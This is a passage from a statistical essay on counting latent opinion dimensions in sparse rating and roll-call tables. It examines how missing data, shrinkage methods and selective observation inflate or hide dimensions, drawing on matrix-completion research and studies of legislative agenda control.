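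An analyst can reduce the signal part of the noise by fitting only the observed ratings instead of filling in zeros. *Phase transition in PCA with missing data* (Ipsen and Hansen, 2019) shows that, with such a method, random gaps multiply the signal-to-noise ratio by p. The threshold in the running example then falls to 0.05, which is still too high to detect the second dimension. In the paper's simulations, the estimated direction of a dimension goes abruptly from nearly useless to fairly accurate as the share of missing data falls. Photographs of faces matched the theory closely, but handwritten digits and recipes did not, probably because the noise differed between columns. Opinion data are likely to have the same problem.

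How the ratings are spread over people also matters. Suppose two designs each produce 20,000 ratings of 1,000 statements. By Ipsen and Hansen's formula, 20 people who each rated every statement would reveal the second dimension, although not precisely, while 1,000 people who each rated 2% of the statements would not. Missing ratings therefore have a different effect from a smaller sample, though researchers often treat the two as equivalent. Twenty people may not represent the public, and their ratings don't show where anyone else stands. But researchers looking for weak dimensions could ask a moderate number of people for many ratings each, or limit the number of statements.

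The analyst needs to subtract average effects before filling missing cells with zeros. If ratings run from 1 to 7 with an average of 4 and the analyst skips this step, the average squared signal is about 16.3 instead of 0.33. With 2% of ratings observed, the detection threshold then rises to about 0.85 per cell, and even the first dimension falls below it. Zero-filling also relies on every cell being equally likely to be observed, and the next section examines what happens when that isn't true.

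### Methods built for sparse tables

The noise edge is less reliable when each person gives few ratings. Before the division by p, the edge in the running example is about 10.3. One person with more than 80 ratings, four times the average, would produce a singular value at least that large even if those ratings were unrelated to anyone else's, and the resulting component would describe only that person. Even with equal observation probabilities, a few people with unusually many or extreme ratings can raise the largest noise singular value a few percent above the edge.

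OptSpace, an algorithm by Keshavan, Montanari and Oh, deals with busy people by trimming. It sets to zero every row and column with more than twice the average number of ratings. Keshavan and Oh (2009), in *OptSpace*, add a way to estimate the rank from the trimmed table's singular values s₁, s₂ and so on. They choose the i that minimizes

(sᵢ₊₁ + s₁√(i/ε)) / sᵢ,

where ε is the number of ratings divided by √(nm), or 20 in the running example. The ratio is small where a large singular value precedes a much smaller one, and the term with the square root discourages large ranks. They prove that the estimate is right with high probability if ε exceeds the rank times a constant, which depends on how unequal the dimensions are.

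That guarantee assumes ratings without noise. In the complete running example, the rule finds two dimensions when there is no noise. With noise, the ratio is 0.36 for one dimension and 0.49 for two, so the rule selects one, even though the second singular value is almost three times the noise edge. This happens because the drop from the first dimension to the second is proportionally bigger than the drop from the second to the noise. The rule therefore suits dimensions of similar strength better than one dominant division plus several smaller ones. Trimming is also a problem on platforms where a few people do most of the rating, because it discards the people the analyst knows most about.

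Chatterjee (2012), in *Matrix estimation by Universal Singular Value Thresholding*, proposes a threshold that can be set without knowing the rank or the noise. The method rescales the ratings to lie between −1 and 1, fills the gaps with zeros, and keeps singular values above (2 + η)√(np), where n is the longer side of the table, p is the fraction of ratings observed, and η is a small number such as 0.01. Dividing the kept components by p gives the estimate of M.

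The threshold is safe because it assumes the largest variance that ratings on this scale can have. For agree/disagree votes, coded as 1 and −1, that assumption is nearly exact when most cells are empty, and the threshold lies just above the noise edge. For graded ratings, the threshold can be far too high. If the running example used a scale from 1 to 7, the threshold would be about 1,350 in the units of the table above, and neither dimension would exceed it. Chatterjee gives a lower threshold for when the noise variance is known, but it is only about 1% lower when 2% of cells are observed. Chatterjee designed the method to estimate M rather than to count dimensions, and also warns against using it "as is".

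Saade, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2015), in *Matrix Completion from Fewer Entries*, replace the zero-filled table with another matrix, the Bethe Hessian. It has a row and a column for every person and every item. If Yᵢⱼ is a recorded rating, the entry linking person i to item j is −½ sinh(2βYᵢⱼ), and the diagonal entry for person i is

1 + Σⱼ sinh²(βYᵢⱼ),

summed over the items that person rated. Items get diagonal entries in the same way. The analyst sets β so that the sum of tanh²(βYᵢⱼ) over all ratings equals √(nm). The estimated rank is the number of negative eigenvalues.

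A person with many ratings has many off-diagonal entries but also a large diagonal entry. These offset each other, so the eigenvalues of false components from such people mostly stay positive. In one artificial table with 10,000 rows and columns, rank five and an average of 15 ratings per row, exactly five eigenvalues were negative, and they were well separated from the rest. In tests of filling in missing cells, the estimated rank worked about as well as the true one.

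In their theory, rank r becomes detectable at about r√(nm) ratings, times a constant that approaches 1 as r grows. In a square table that is roughly r ratings per person, about half of what exact completion needs. This assumes noiseless ratings and dimensions of equal strength. The calculation extends to noisy ratings and unequal dimensions if each person gives enough ratings. A dimension is then detectable when its variance per cell exceeds the average squared rating divided by the number of ratings per person. Without noise, the running example's threshold would be 0.33/20, or about 0.017, and the second dimension would exceed it. With noise, the threshold is 1.33/20, or about 0.066, the same as for zero-filling. The Bethe Hessian protects against false components in very sparse tables, but it doesn't recover the second dimension, which would take about 44 ratings per person.

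### Why shrinkage can leave too many dimensions

Many analysts fit the observed ratings with Soft-Impute, which penalizes the sum of the singular values, and then count the components that remain instead of choosing a threshold. For a complete table, this fit amounts to subtracting a constant λ from every singular value and setting any negative results to zero.

*Incomplete Matrix Regression* (Fouda, Labbe and Oualkacha, 2026) compares Soft-Impute with the paper's own method, IMR, tuning both by cross-validation. In simulated tables with a true rank of 14 and 80% of the cells missing, Soft-Impute's average estimated rank rose from 13.5 for 400 × 400 tables to 15.7 for 1,000 × 1,000 tables. In a second set of simulations, with a true rank of 15 and 70% to 95% missing, Soft-Impute "consistently overestimates the rank". IMR found the exact rank every time with up to 90% missing, but it also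 used the recorded row and column traits that produced ten of the fifteen dimensions, so it had much less to infer.

The rank is overestimated because a single λ determines both how many singular values remain and how much they shrink. In the complete running example, a λ of about 63 removes all the noise, but it also subtracts 63 from the two real singular values, which makes predictions worse. A smaller λ distorts the real dimensions less but lets some noise through. By a rough calculation, the squared error is lowest when λ is about 57. The real components then have singular values of about 492 and 122, and about 40 false components remain, with singular values no larger than about 6. These hardly affect predictions, but each adds one to the rank. The excess in the simulations by Fouda and colleagues was much smaller, perhaps because the software can also cap the rank.

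Nadakuditi explains that no penalty of this type avoids the conflict, because strong components need little shrinkage and weak ones need a lot. The best shrinkage rule for a square table, which Gavish and Donoho also give, replaces a singular value s with √(s² − 4nσ²) if s is above the noise edge and with zero otherwise. In the complete running example, it subtracts about 4 from the first dimension's singular value and 12 from the second's, and removes all the noise components. Anyone using Soft-Impute to count dimensions should at least ignore components that are tiny compared with the rest.

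Different programs can estimate very different ranks from the same real data. Fouda and colleagues fitted five models to MovieLens 1M, a collection of a million film ratings in which about 96% of the cells are empty, and got ranks of 2, 9, 11, 13 and 63. The rank-63 model had a typical error of 0.852 stars on unseen ratings, compared with 0.860 for the rank-11 model. Some of the difference in rank arises because the ranks count different things. The rank-11 model handles average effects, age, gender and genre separately, while Soft-Impute's rank of 9 has to cover the average effects too.

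### The participation ratio

A count changes by a whole unit when a singular value crosses the threshold. The participation ratio avoids this by weighting dimensions by their strength. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the squared singular values, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

Five equally strong dimensions give a ratio of 5. In the first section's example, the economic and trust axes have squared singular values of 64 and 16, so the ratio is 80²/(64² + 16²), or about 1.5. The two dimensions of the running example give 1.2. Replacing the second dimension with ten dimensions of 0.003 each would still give 1.2, although the rank would rise from two to eleven. The ratio therefore describes how concentrated disagreement is and can't replace a count of dimensions.

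It is also biased when researchers observe only some of the people and items that interest them. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that for P rows and Q columns

1/(measured ratio) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1/(true ratio)

on average, if all three numbers are large and the rows and columns are similar in size. For example, a true ratio of 50 in a table of 200 × 100 would come out at about 29.

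Noise has the opposite effect, raising the ratio from 1.2 to about 19 in the running example with no missing ratings. When only 2% of ratings are observed and the analyst fills the gaps with zeros, the ratio exceeds 400, which mostly reflects how empty the table is.

Chun and colleagues trace the sampling bias to products in which the same row or column appears twice by accident. Their correction averages only over products of different rows and columns. The denominator, for instance, uses sets of four ratings in which two people both rated the same two items. In a sparse table, the correction skips any product with a missing rating. The running example still has about 40,000 complete sets of four, enough to estimate the denominator to within roughly 10%.

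This correction doesn't remove the noise from the numerator, which contains squared ratings, so the result would still be about 19. To remove that noise, Chun and colleagues need two independent measurements of every cell. Neuroscientists can show an animal the same image twice, but few platforms ask people to rate the same statement again. With a reliable outside estimate of the noise variance, an analyst could subtract the noise and get back to about 1.2.

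The sparse version also assumes that whether a rating is missing does not depend on which people and items are in the sample. If people with strong views rate more statements, they appear in more of the complete sets of four, and the corrected ratio describes them better than it describes everyone else.

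## How selective observation adds dimensions

When observation probabilities differ between cells, filling the gaps with zeros can give the table more dimensions than the complete matrix has. Fitting only the observed cells avoids this problem, but it doesn't help if people's reactions determine which ratings they record, because the recorded ratings then have the wrong averages.

### Uneven exposure in a zero-filled table

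Let P be the matrix of observation probabilities πᵢⱼ. If missing ratings are filled with zeros and selection doesn't depend on the noise, the expected value of each cell is πᵢⱼMᵢⱼ, so the expected table is the cell-by-cell product of P and M.

To find its rank, we can write both matrices as sums of products, πᵢⱼ = Σₐ xᵢₐyⱼₐ and Mᵢⱼ = Σₖ uᵢₖvⱼₖ. Then

πᵢⱼMᵢⱼ = Σₐ Σₖ (xᵢₐuᵢₖ)(yⱼₐvⱼₖ).

Each pairing of an exposure pattern with a value dimension adds one term to the expected table, a number for the person times a number for the item. The table's rank is therefore at most the number of exposure patterns times the number of value dimensions, or rank(P) × rank(M). It can reach that bound, so two exposure patterns and two value dimensions can look like four dimensions.

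In the first section's example, suppose Ana and Ben, who are on the economic left, each see the left-wing statements A and B with probability 0.9 and the right-wing statements C and D with probability 0.1. The probabilities are reversed for Carla and Dev. P then has rank two. After we subtract the average of 4 and fill the gaps with zeros, the expected entries are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
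|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.7 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Ben | 0.9 | 2.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Carla | −0.1 | −0.3 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| Dev | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Dividing by the overall observation rate of 0.5 gives singular values of 8, 6.4, 4 and 3.2, whereas the complete matrix has only 8 and 4. The component at 6.4 appears because people mostly see statements they like, which makes the average rating seem to be 5.6 instead of 4. Subtracting averages from the filled table removes this component, but the one at 3.2 remains, so the analyst counts three dimensions. On this false third axis, Ana and Dev both favour statements A and D, although in the complete table each gives one of these statements a 7 and the other a 1.

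Exposure groups can add false dimensions even when they are unrelated to opinion. Suppose the 1,000 people and 1,000 statements of the running example are each split at random into two equal groups, and each group of people gives about 18 of every 20 ratings to a different group of statements. Every value dimension then gains a false copy with 0.8 times its singular value. The real dimensions have singular values of 548 and 173, so the copies have 438 and 139. With 2% of cells observed, a dimension needs a singular value of about 257 to be detectable in the zero-filled table. The analyst would detect the first real dimension and its copy but miss the second real dimension, and would therefore count two dimensions, the correct number, even though one of them is false.

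Often the same hidden factors influence both what people see and what they like. Jedra, Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Observation Bias to Improve Matrix Completion*, build a model in which each person and each item has a position on a sphere, and the observation probability rises with the sum of the products of their positions. With two hidden factors the sphere is a circle. If positions are spread evenly around it and the rating is the cosine of the angle Δ between person and item, the expected zero-filled entry is proportional to

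(1 + cos Δ) cos Δ = ½ + cos Δ + ½ cos 2Δ.

The ½ is an average effect, and cos Δ contains the two real dimensions. The last term adds two false dimensions, half as strong as the real ones. Two people on opposite sides of the circle disagree about everything, but they have the same position on both false dimensions.

In *Matrix Completion with Data-Dependent Missingness Probabilities*, Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021) let the probability of observing an entry of M be an unknown function f of that entry's value. In one of their examples, entries lie between −1 and 1 and f(M) = 0.5M² + 0.3, so the probability rises from 0.3 for a neutral entry to 0.8 for an extreme one. If missing entries are filled with zeros, the expected value of an entry is 0.3M + 0.5M³. Because of the cubic term, the expected matrix can have two dimensions when M has one, and as many as six when M has two.

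Their simulations measure error rather than rank, but they show that the distortion is large. On 500 × 500 tables, ordinary singular-value thresholding had a mean squared error of 0.060 to 0.063, while a version that also estimates f and divides by it had an error of 0.007 to 0.033. We calculate that, for entries spread evenly between −1 and 1, treating f as constant accounts for about 0.053 of the ordinary method's error, which is most of it. A larger table with the same f would not reduce that part.

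### Differences in activity alone

Suppose some people rate more than others, some items attract more ratings than others, and the probability of observing a rating is the person's rate times the item's rate. The matrix of these probabilities, P, then has rank one. By the product bound, it can't raise the rank, as long as the analyst has removed the average effects before filling the gaps. The positions of less active people move towards zero, but no new axis appears.

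The results in *Missingness-Adaptive Factor Identification in High-Dimensional Data* (Zeng, Zeng and Zhu, 2026) fit this prediction. Zeng, Zeng and Zhu simulated tables with five real factors and three blocks of variables observed at different rates. Whether a value was observed did not depend on the value itself. Their own method and six competitors all found fewer than five factors on average. The competitors also undercounted when the data were complete, so missing data explain only part of the shortfall.

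Real exposure is usually more complicated than a product of two rates. Mao, Wong and Chen (2018), in *Matrix Completion under Low-Rank Missing Mechanism*, assume that a few hidden factors determine the observation probabilities through a logistic curve. For a set of Yahoo music ratings, they estimate that the most likely cell was about 24,000 times as likely to be observed as the least likely.

The curve also makes the product bound less useful. In their simulations, 11 hidden factors behind the probabilities produced a 600 × 600 matrix of estimated probabilities with full rank, 600, so the bound allows any rank at all. In practice, the number of false dimensions depends on how many patterns in P are strong enough to stand out from the noise.

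### Ratings recorded because of the reaction itself

Now suppose the analyst fits only the observed cells, but people decide whether to record a rating after they have reacted. Let the reaction be y = M + noise, with normal noise of variance s², and let h(y) be the chance that a person with reaction y records it. The chance of observation given M is the average of h over possible reactions,

g(M) = ∫ h(y) φ(y − M) dy,

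where φ is the density of the noise. For normal noise, the derivative of φ(y − M) with respect to M is φ(y − M)(y − M)/s². Differentiating g therefore gives

g′(M) = (1/s²) ∫ (y − M) h(y) φ(y − M) dy.

The mean recorded rating is ∫ y h(y) φ(y − M) dy divided by g(M), so the last integral equals g(M) times the difference between the mean recorded rating and M. Rearranging gives

mean recorded rating = M + s² g′(M)/g(M) = M + s² d log g(M)/dM.

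The bias depends on how steeply the logarithm of the response rate changes with M. If people record only positive reactions, with M = 0 and s² = 1, the formula gives about 0.8, the value in the first section.

Some kinds of selection add no dimensions. If each extra point of reaction multiplies the chance of recording by the same factor, log g has a constant slope. With noise of variance 1 and a chance that doubles with every point, all recorded ratings are too high by 0.69 on average, and the overall average absorbs this shift. If the factor varies between people or between items, the person or item effects absorb the shift. Only a factor that depends on a product of personal and item traits would add a dimension.

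If log g is a quadratic function of M, the bias is a multiple of M plus a constant. Selection then stretches or shrinks disagreement without adding a dimension. This can happen even when people respond mainly to what they feel strongly about, so a U-shaped response rate doesn't by itself imply extra dimensions.

The rank can rise when the bias is a curved function of M. Suppose the bias includes a term βM². With one dimension, M = uv, where u is the person's position and v is the item's, so the new term is βu²v². This is also a person number times an item number, but it isn't a multiple of uv, so it adds a second dimension. With two dimensions, squaring u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ gives three new products, built from u₁², u₁u₂ and u₂², for a total of up to five dimensions, and three dimensions can become nine in the same way.

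Squaring also mixes the average effects. If people differ only in generosity aᵢ and items only in popularity bⱼ, there is no value dimension. But (aᵢ + bⱼ)² contains the term 2aᵢbⱼ, which adds a false axis by making generous people appear to have a special liking for popular items.

These false axes can be too weak to matter. When people record only positive reactions, the mean recorded rating near M = 0 is roughly 0.80 + 0.36M + 0.11M². For the first dimension of the running example, which has a variance of 0.3 per cell, this leaves a real axis with a variance of about 0.04 and adds a false one with a variance of about 0.004. Generosity and popularity with a variance of 0.5 each would add another false axis with a variance of about 0.012. Twenty ratings per person would be too few to reveal either false axis.

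### People who respond only when they feel strongly

Mao and colleagues report that users of film sites tend to rate the films they "prefer or dislike most" and leave the rest unrated. If people record a reaction only when it is more than 2 points from neutral, and the noise has variance 1, the formula gives these values, with mirror images for negative M.

| Systematic rating M | Chance of recording | Mean recorded rating |
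|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 2.03 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.48 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 84% | 3.29 |

A mild preference of 0.5 looks four times as strong as it is, because people who hold it record their reaction only when noise pushes it past 2 points. A preference of 2 looks only slightly stronger than one of 0.5. The recorded averages are therefore roughly either −2.5 or 2.5.

How many dimensions this adds depends on how positions are distributed. If there is one axis, with all people equally far from the centre and all items equally far from it, M takes only two values and the rank stays at one. With two axes, selective observation can add dimensions even when these distances are equal. Suppose again that people and items are spread evenly around a circle and M equals 2 cos Δ, so that each real dimension has a variance of 1 per cell. In the recorded averages, the variance of each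 real dimension rises to about 2.8. Two false dimensions also appear, with singular values about a quarter as large as the real ones and a variance of about 0.17 each, more than five times that of the running example's second dimension. Even weaker pairs of false dimensions follow because the curve in the table is not an exact cubic.

An analyst would see two strong dimensions and two weaker ones in these data, and could not tell from the ratings alone that the weaker two are false. They would even help predict new recorded ratings, so cross-validation on data collected the same way would tend to keep them.

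### Why low response rates can make selection harmless

Sportisse and colleagues describe selection on the response with a logistic curve, whose steepness and midpoint can differ between items. Such a curve is nearly exponential where the chance of recording is low. For a curve with steepness k, the formula for the mean recorded rating gives a bias of exactly

ks² × (1 − average of h(y) among recorded reactions).

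If no reaction has more than a 5% chance of being recorded, the factor in brackets lies between 0.95 and 1. With k and s² both equal to 1, the bias then varies by at most 0.05 points across the table, and the average effects absorb nearly all of it. Differences in steepness between items only change the item effects.

When some reactions are almost always recorded and others almost never are, the factor ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 1, and the bias is strongly curved. A low overall response rate therefore doesn't rule out a strongly curved bias. In the example of people with strong feelings, every extreme reaction enters the data but few neutral ones do.

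### Exposure mistaken for values

A false dimension can also appear when nobody disagrees. Suppose a platform records only likes, and the analyst codes a like as 1 and everything else as 0. Half the users see 90% of the sports posts and 10% of the cooking posts, and the other half see the reverse. Everyone likes 60% of the posts they see on either topic. The average entry is then 0.54 for the topic a user mostly sees and 0.06 for the other. After subtracting the overall average of 0.30, the analyst finds a clean axis that separates the two groups. The axis reflects only what the platform showed people, so the true number of value dimensions is zero.

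Graded ratings carry the same risk if the analyst does not subtract the average before filling in missing ratings with zeros. In the running example with two exposure groups and an average rating of 4, the exposure pattern alone would produce a singular value of 4 × 0.8 × 1,000, or 3,200, almost six times that of the strongest real dimension.

Geneticists face a similar problem when laboratory work leaves gaps in DNA data. *RADpainter and fineRADstructure* describes a principal component analysis of a table that recorded only whether each gene variant was present in the data. The samples clustered both by subspecies and by the sequencing library in which the laboratory had processed them, so the gaps reflected both a real biological difference and an artifact of processing. The ancestry groups the software found in the genetic data did not correspond to the libraries.

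An analyst can run the same check on ratings by decomposing the table of filled and empty cells separately and comparing its axes with those of the ratings. A close match may mean that exposure distorted the estimated values, or that people's real values determined what they were exposed to.

Jedra and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with Glance, a service that shows personalised items on phone lock screens. Someone with no interest in sport is unlikely to spend time on an item about basketball, and the recommendation algorithm is unlikely to show them one. Their method uses the pattern of observed cells to work out which users and items are similar, then predicts engagement from those similarities. On more than a million interactions, its squared error was 28 times smaller than that of a standard method. Exposure can evidently reveal a lot about preferences, but better prediction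 doesn't identify which parts of the exposure pattern reflect what users care about and which reflect the algorithm's earlier predictions.

Methods that use the pattern of missing ratings as data can give too high a count of the dimensions in the ratings. Sportisse and colleagues propose placing a table showing which ratings are present next to the ratings themselves and fitting one low-rank model to both. This can improve estimates of the missing ratings, but the rank of the combined table includes every axis from either table. If the ratings have two axes and the pattern of missing ratings has three, and they share one, the combined rank is four.

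### When selection adds no dimension

Three conditions together rule out inflation from selection:

- Whether a cell is observed may depend on people's and items' positions in any way, but given those positions it doesn't depend on the noise in the rating.
- The analyst fits the model, including average effects, to the observed cells alone and puts no values in the empty ones.
- The observed cells overlap enough that no other matrix of equal or lower rank fits them equally well.

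Under the first condition, the mean of each recorded rating is its entry in M. The expected squared error of a candidate matrix on the observed cells is a constant for noise plus the probability-weighted sum from the section on cross-validation, and that sum is zero when the candidate equals M. A model with the true number of dimensions can therefore reach the minimum, however uneven the probabilities are, and any further dimension can only fit noise. In the circle example where people mostly see what they like, a fit to the observed cells needs two dimensions, while the zero-filled table has four. The third condition excludes cases like the two groups in the second section who judge different topics, where one dimension fits as well as two.

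These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since exponential selection on the response violates the first condition and still adds no dimensions. Even when the conditions hold, ordinary estimation errors can occur, such as an information criterion accepting false axes when ratings are sparse.

The first condition is the hard one to check. Bhattacharya and Chatterjee estimate the curve f by grouping cells with similar estimated values of M and computing the share observed in each group. A flat curve suggests that selection doesn't depend on M. A sloping or U-shaped curve shows that it does, but the curve would look the same whether people avoided an item they already disliked or rated it and then withheld a lukewarm reaction. Only withholding the reaction violates the condition.

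### Few simulations report the estimated rank

Simulations of factor counting with missing data mostly leave out selective observation. Goretzko (2021), in *Factor Retention in Exploratory Factor Analysis With Missing Data*, tested four ways of choosing the number of factors under 324 conditions, with 10% or 25% of values missing. The gaps were either completely random or dependent on observed values. Accuracy differed between these two kinds of gap by about one percentage point or less for all but one combination of methods, where the difference was 4.8 points. This is reassuring for questionnaires with modest gaps of these kinds, but the study did not test gaps that depend on the missing answers.

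Mao and colleagues come closer, because they report estimated ranks under strongly uneven observation. Their matrices had a true rank of 11, and about 20% of the cells were observed.

| Method | Average estimated rank, 600 × 600 | Average estimated rank, 800 × 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten versions of their weighted method | 53 to 66 | 67 to 89 |
| Soft-Impute, with no correction for uneven observation | 51 | 64 |
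| Weighting by activity and popularity only | 168 | 216 |
| Another method with no correction | 1 | 1 |

Most of these ranks are far too high, but selection is probably not the main reason. Mao and colleagues generated the observation probabilities separately from the ratings, and the noise didn't affect those probabilities, so selection alone should not create extra dimensions in a fit to the observed cells. Penalized fits tend to keep many tiny components even when cells are missing at random, as the section on singular values explained. Correcting for uneven observation reduced the error in the estimated ratings but didn't bring the rank closer to 11. The simulation can't separate the effects of selection and the penalty because it has no comparison run in which every cell had the same observation probability.

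Only the derivation above and invented examples therefore support the claim that selection on the response inflates the number of dimensions. The formula is exact for normal noise, but it doesn't determine how curved the bias is on real platforms or how often a false axis is strong enough to detect. A direct test would take a complete table with known dimensions, make one copy with cells hidden at random and another with the same number hidden per person according to the strength of the reaction, and apply the same counting method to both.

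## How selective observation hides dimensions, with evidence from legislatures

Selective observation can also make the count too low. A dimension drops out of the estimate when the recorded judgements contain too little disagreement along it. This can happen because people rarely judge the items that would reveal the dimension, or because the people who take part differ less from one another on it than those who don't.

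### Items that people rarely judge

Suppose a second dimension affects only 30% of statements, and people judge those statements a tenth as often as the rest. The affected statements supply about 4% of the ratings, or 0.03/(0.03 + 0.70). Held-out tests therefore give the dimension little weight, as the section on cross-validation explained. The analyst also loses information that reweighting cannot restore.

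To recognise a dimension that only these statements involve, the analyst needs people who have judged at least two of them, because only those people show whether reactions to the statements are correlated. In the running example, 1,000 people each give about 20 ratings to 1,000 statements. Even observation would produce about 18,000 pairs of ratings in which the same person judged two affected statements. The uneven observation above produces about 340, although there are almost 45,000 possible pairs of affected statements. About 80% of people have judged at most one affected statement. A sevenfold drop in the affected statements' share of the ratings has therefore reduced the number of useful pairs more than fiftyfold.

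### People who don't take part

The second mechanism works even if every participant judges every statement. Suppose distrust of companies and distrust of government are independent traits, each normally distributed with variance 1, and people join an online consultation only if the sum of the two is above average.

We can describe people by the sum and the difference of the two traits, each divided by √2 so that it also has variance 1. Selection doesn't change the distribution of the difference, but it keeps only half of the bell curve for the sum, which reduces the sum's variance to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36. Among participants, each trait therefore has a variance of (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, and the covariance between them is (0.36 − 1)/2 = −0.32. The correlation is −0.32/0.68, or about −0.47. People who trust companies join only if they distrust the government enough to make up for it, so two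 unrelated attitudes appear negatively correlated. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox.

The rank is still two, but one dimension has lost almost two thirds of its variance. Suppose each dimension contributed a variance of 0.15 per cell in the whole population, and the analyst has a table the size of the running example with 2% of cells observed. The zero-filling formula from the section on singular values then gives a detection threshold of about 0.065, so a random sample of people would reveal both dimensions. Among the self-selected participants, the threshold is about 0.060 but the sum contributes only 0.054, so the analyst finds one dimension. If only the most distrustful tenth of people joined, the variance along the sum would fall to 0.17 of its original value. Recruiting more people in the same way would reduce the noise but not restore the missing variation.

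### Legislatures and the votes that never happen

Researchers have studied selective observation longest in legislatures, because party leaders largely decide what members vote on. Members of the US Congress miss few votes, so a table with a row for each member and a column for each vote has few gaps. But the table includes only proposals that reached a recorded vote. A proposal that leaders blocked has no column, and nothing in the table shows that it was left out.

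NOMINATE, developed by the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, is the best-known method for placing legislators on axes. Researchers usually judge the number of axes by how much each one reduces prediction errors, compared with a baseline that predicts every member votes with the majority. If 40 of 100 members vote with the minority, the baseline makes 40 errors. A model that makes only 10 has removed 30 of them, a proportional reduction of 0.75. There is no formal test for when to stop adding axes, so the count depends partly on the researcher's judgement.

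Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, compared floor votes in the House of Representatives with cosponsorship, in which members add their names to a colleague's bill. Members can cosponsor a bill even if leaders never let it reach the floor. The comparison covers the two Congresses from 1993 to 1996, with more than 3,000 cosponsored bills and more than 1,000 recorded votes in each. Talbert and Potoski counted an added dimension if it raised the proportional reduction in error by more than two percentage points.

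They found four dimensions of cosponsorship in the first Congress they studied and three in the second, but only one in floor votes. By their own threshold, floor votes would have two dimensions in both Congresses. The main dimension of cosponsorship separated the parties. The others were crime and foreign affairs versus civil rights, farm support versus environmental protection, and fiscal policy.

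Some of the extra dimensions may be false. Talbert and Potoski scored every member who did not cosponsor a bill as zero, the same score that a "no" vote gets on the floor. The average bill had only 14 to 16 cosponsors, so about 96% of the entries were zeros. A zero could mean opposition, indifference or that nobody had asked the member to cosponsor. As the previous section showed, differences in exposure can create axes in a table filled in this way. Talbert and Potoski reply that having few cosponsors only adds noise, and that if members specialise by committee, the committees themselves may follow the real structure of the issues. But serving on the foreign affairs committee helped to predict members' positions on the second axis, so those positions could reflect their work as well as their values.

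The farm and environment axis is the most convincing of the additional ones. Members' positions on it correlated at 0.70 between the two Congresses, even though control of the House had changed hands. The correlations for the crime and fiscal axes were only 0.32 and 0.34.

Even if all the extra dimensions are real, we can't tell from the comparison why they disappear on the floor, as Talbert and Potoski acknowledge. Leaders may select bills that divide the parties, which is selective observation of items. Or members may trade votes and follow instructions, which would mean the recorded judgements have changed. Analysing cosponsorship of only the bills that later reached the floor could help separate these explanations. If those bills still showed three or four dimensions, the choice of bills could not explain the loss.

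### Control of the agenda

Dougherty, Lynch and Madonna favour the first kind of explanation. In *Partisan Agenda Control and the Dimensionality of Congress*, they argue that leaders can make a House with several dimensions look one-dimensional, mainly through the Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which bills come to the floor. They compare measures of party control with how well one dimension fits the votes, both for single votes and for whole Congresses, from 1875 to 1997. Leaders' power varies far more over this period than it could between two Congresses. But leaders tend to have most control when their party is united and far from its opponents, and a wide gap between the parties can itself make one dimension fit well. A correlation between party control and one-dimensional fit is therefore strong evidence for agenda control only if the comparison holds that gap constant.

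Pooling votes can also lower the number of dimensions observed. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* (Roberts, Smith and Haptonstahl, 2016) analysed votes in both chambers from 1955 to 2008, bill by bill and by policy area. Major bills typically involved several dimensions. Pooling more votes reduced the number of dimensions observed and made the liberal–conservative axis appear more dominant.

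Pooling votes across bills can hide dimensions even when no votes are missing. Suppose a Congress votes 20 times on each of 25 bills, and each bill has its own minor axis, such as a regional interest, that accounts for 20% of the disagreement over that bill. In the pooled table, each minor axis accounts for less than 1% of the disagreement. An analyst would probably find two dimensions in every bill but only one in the whole record.

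But small tables also make false dimensions look stronger. In a table of pure noise for 100 members, the best false axis accounts for about 10% of the variation with 20 votes and about 2% with 500. Even a meaningless extra axis will therefore improve the fit more for a single bill than for a whole Congress. The bill-by-bill results are convincing only to the extent that the improvement exceeds what noise would produce in tables of the same size.

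### Votes that take place but leave no record

In many countries, legislators vote by a show of hands or by voice, and nobody records how each member voted. Ainsley, Carrubba and colleagues (2020), in *Roll-Call Vote Selection*, examined the rules of 145 chambers in 105 countries. Only 18 chambers record every vote by name, and in 105 chambers the usual method leaves no such record. In the 15 chambers where they could work out the share of votes recorded, it averaged 12%. Even in the five chambers where a single member can ask for a recorded vote, the average was below 1%.

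Nobody can count the dimensions in votes without individual records, so Ainsley and colleagues simulated 25 legislatures. Each had 100 members in two parties, and members differed on two policy dimensions. Members always voted for the option closer to their own position. A party requested a recorded vote when the vote would make it look more united than its opponent by enough to make the request worthwhile. The legislatures held an average of 547 votes each, of which 62 were recorded.

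They then counted dimensions from the eigenvalues of each table, once with the scree test (the elbow rule in the table below) and once by keeping every dimension with an eigenvalue above one.

| | All votes | Recorded votes only |
|---|---|---|
| Second dimension missed, elbow rule | 1 of 25 legislatures | 10 of 25 |
| Second dimension missed, eigenvalue above one | 0 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

The recorded votes covered both policy areas, with 42% of them on the dimension where members of the same party differed more. The missing votes were those that would have shown that members line up in a different order on the two dimensions. When a vote split both parties about equally, or split neither, neither had enough of an advantage in unity to justify requesting a recorded vote, so it went unrecorded. An analyst should therefore check both that the data contain a good mix of topics and that the items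 divide people in enough different ways to tell the dimensions apart.

Collecting more records didn't help while the share of recorded votes stayed at about 10%, but raising the share to about a quarter did. The analysis then found the second dimension in 80% to 96% of legislatures, compared with 96% when it used every vote. This suggests that how votes entered the record mattered more than their number.

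However, the simulation makes a second dimension fairly easy to miss, because the parties take opposite sides on both. With equal parties and a typical spread of opinion within them, members' positions on the two dimensions have a correlation of about 0.32 before any selection. The result might differ for a dimension that cut across party lines, since it would be harder to mistake for the party dimension, but parties would also have less reason to have votes on it recorded.

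### Published and unpublished votes in Switzerland

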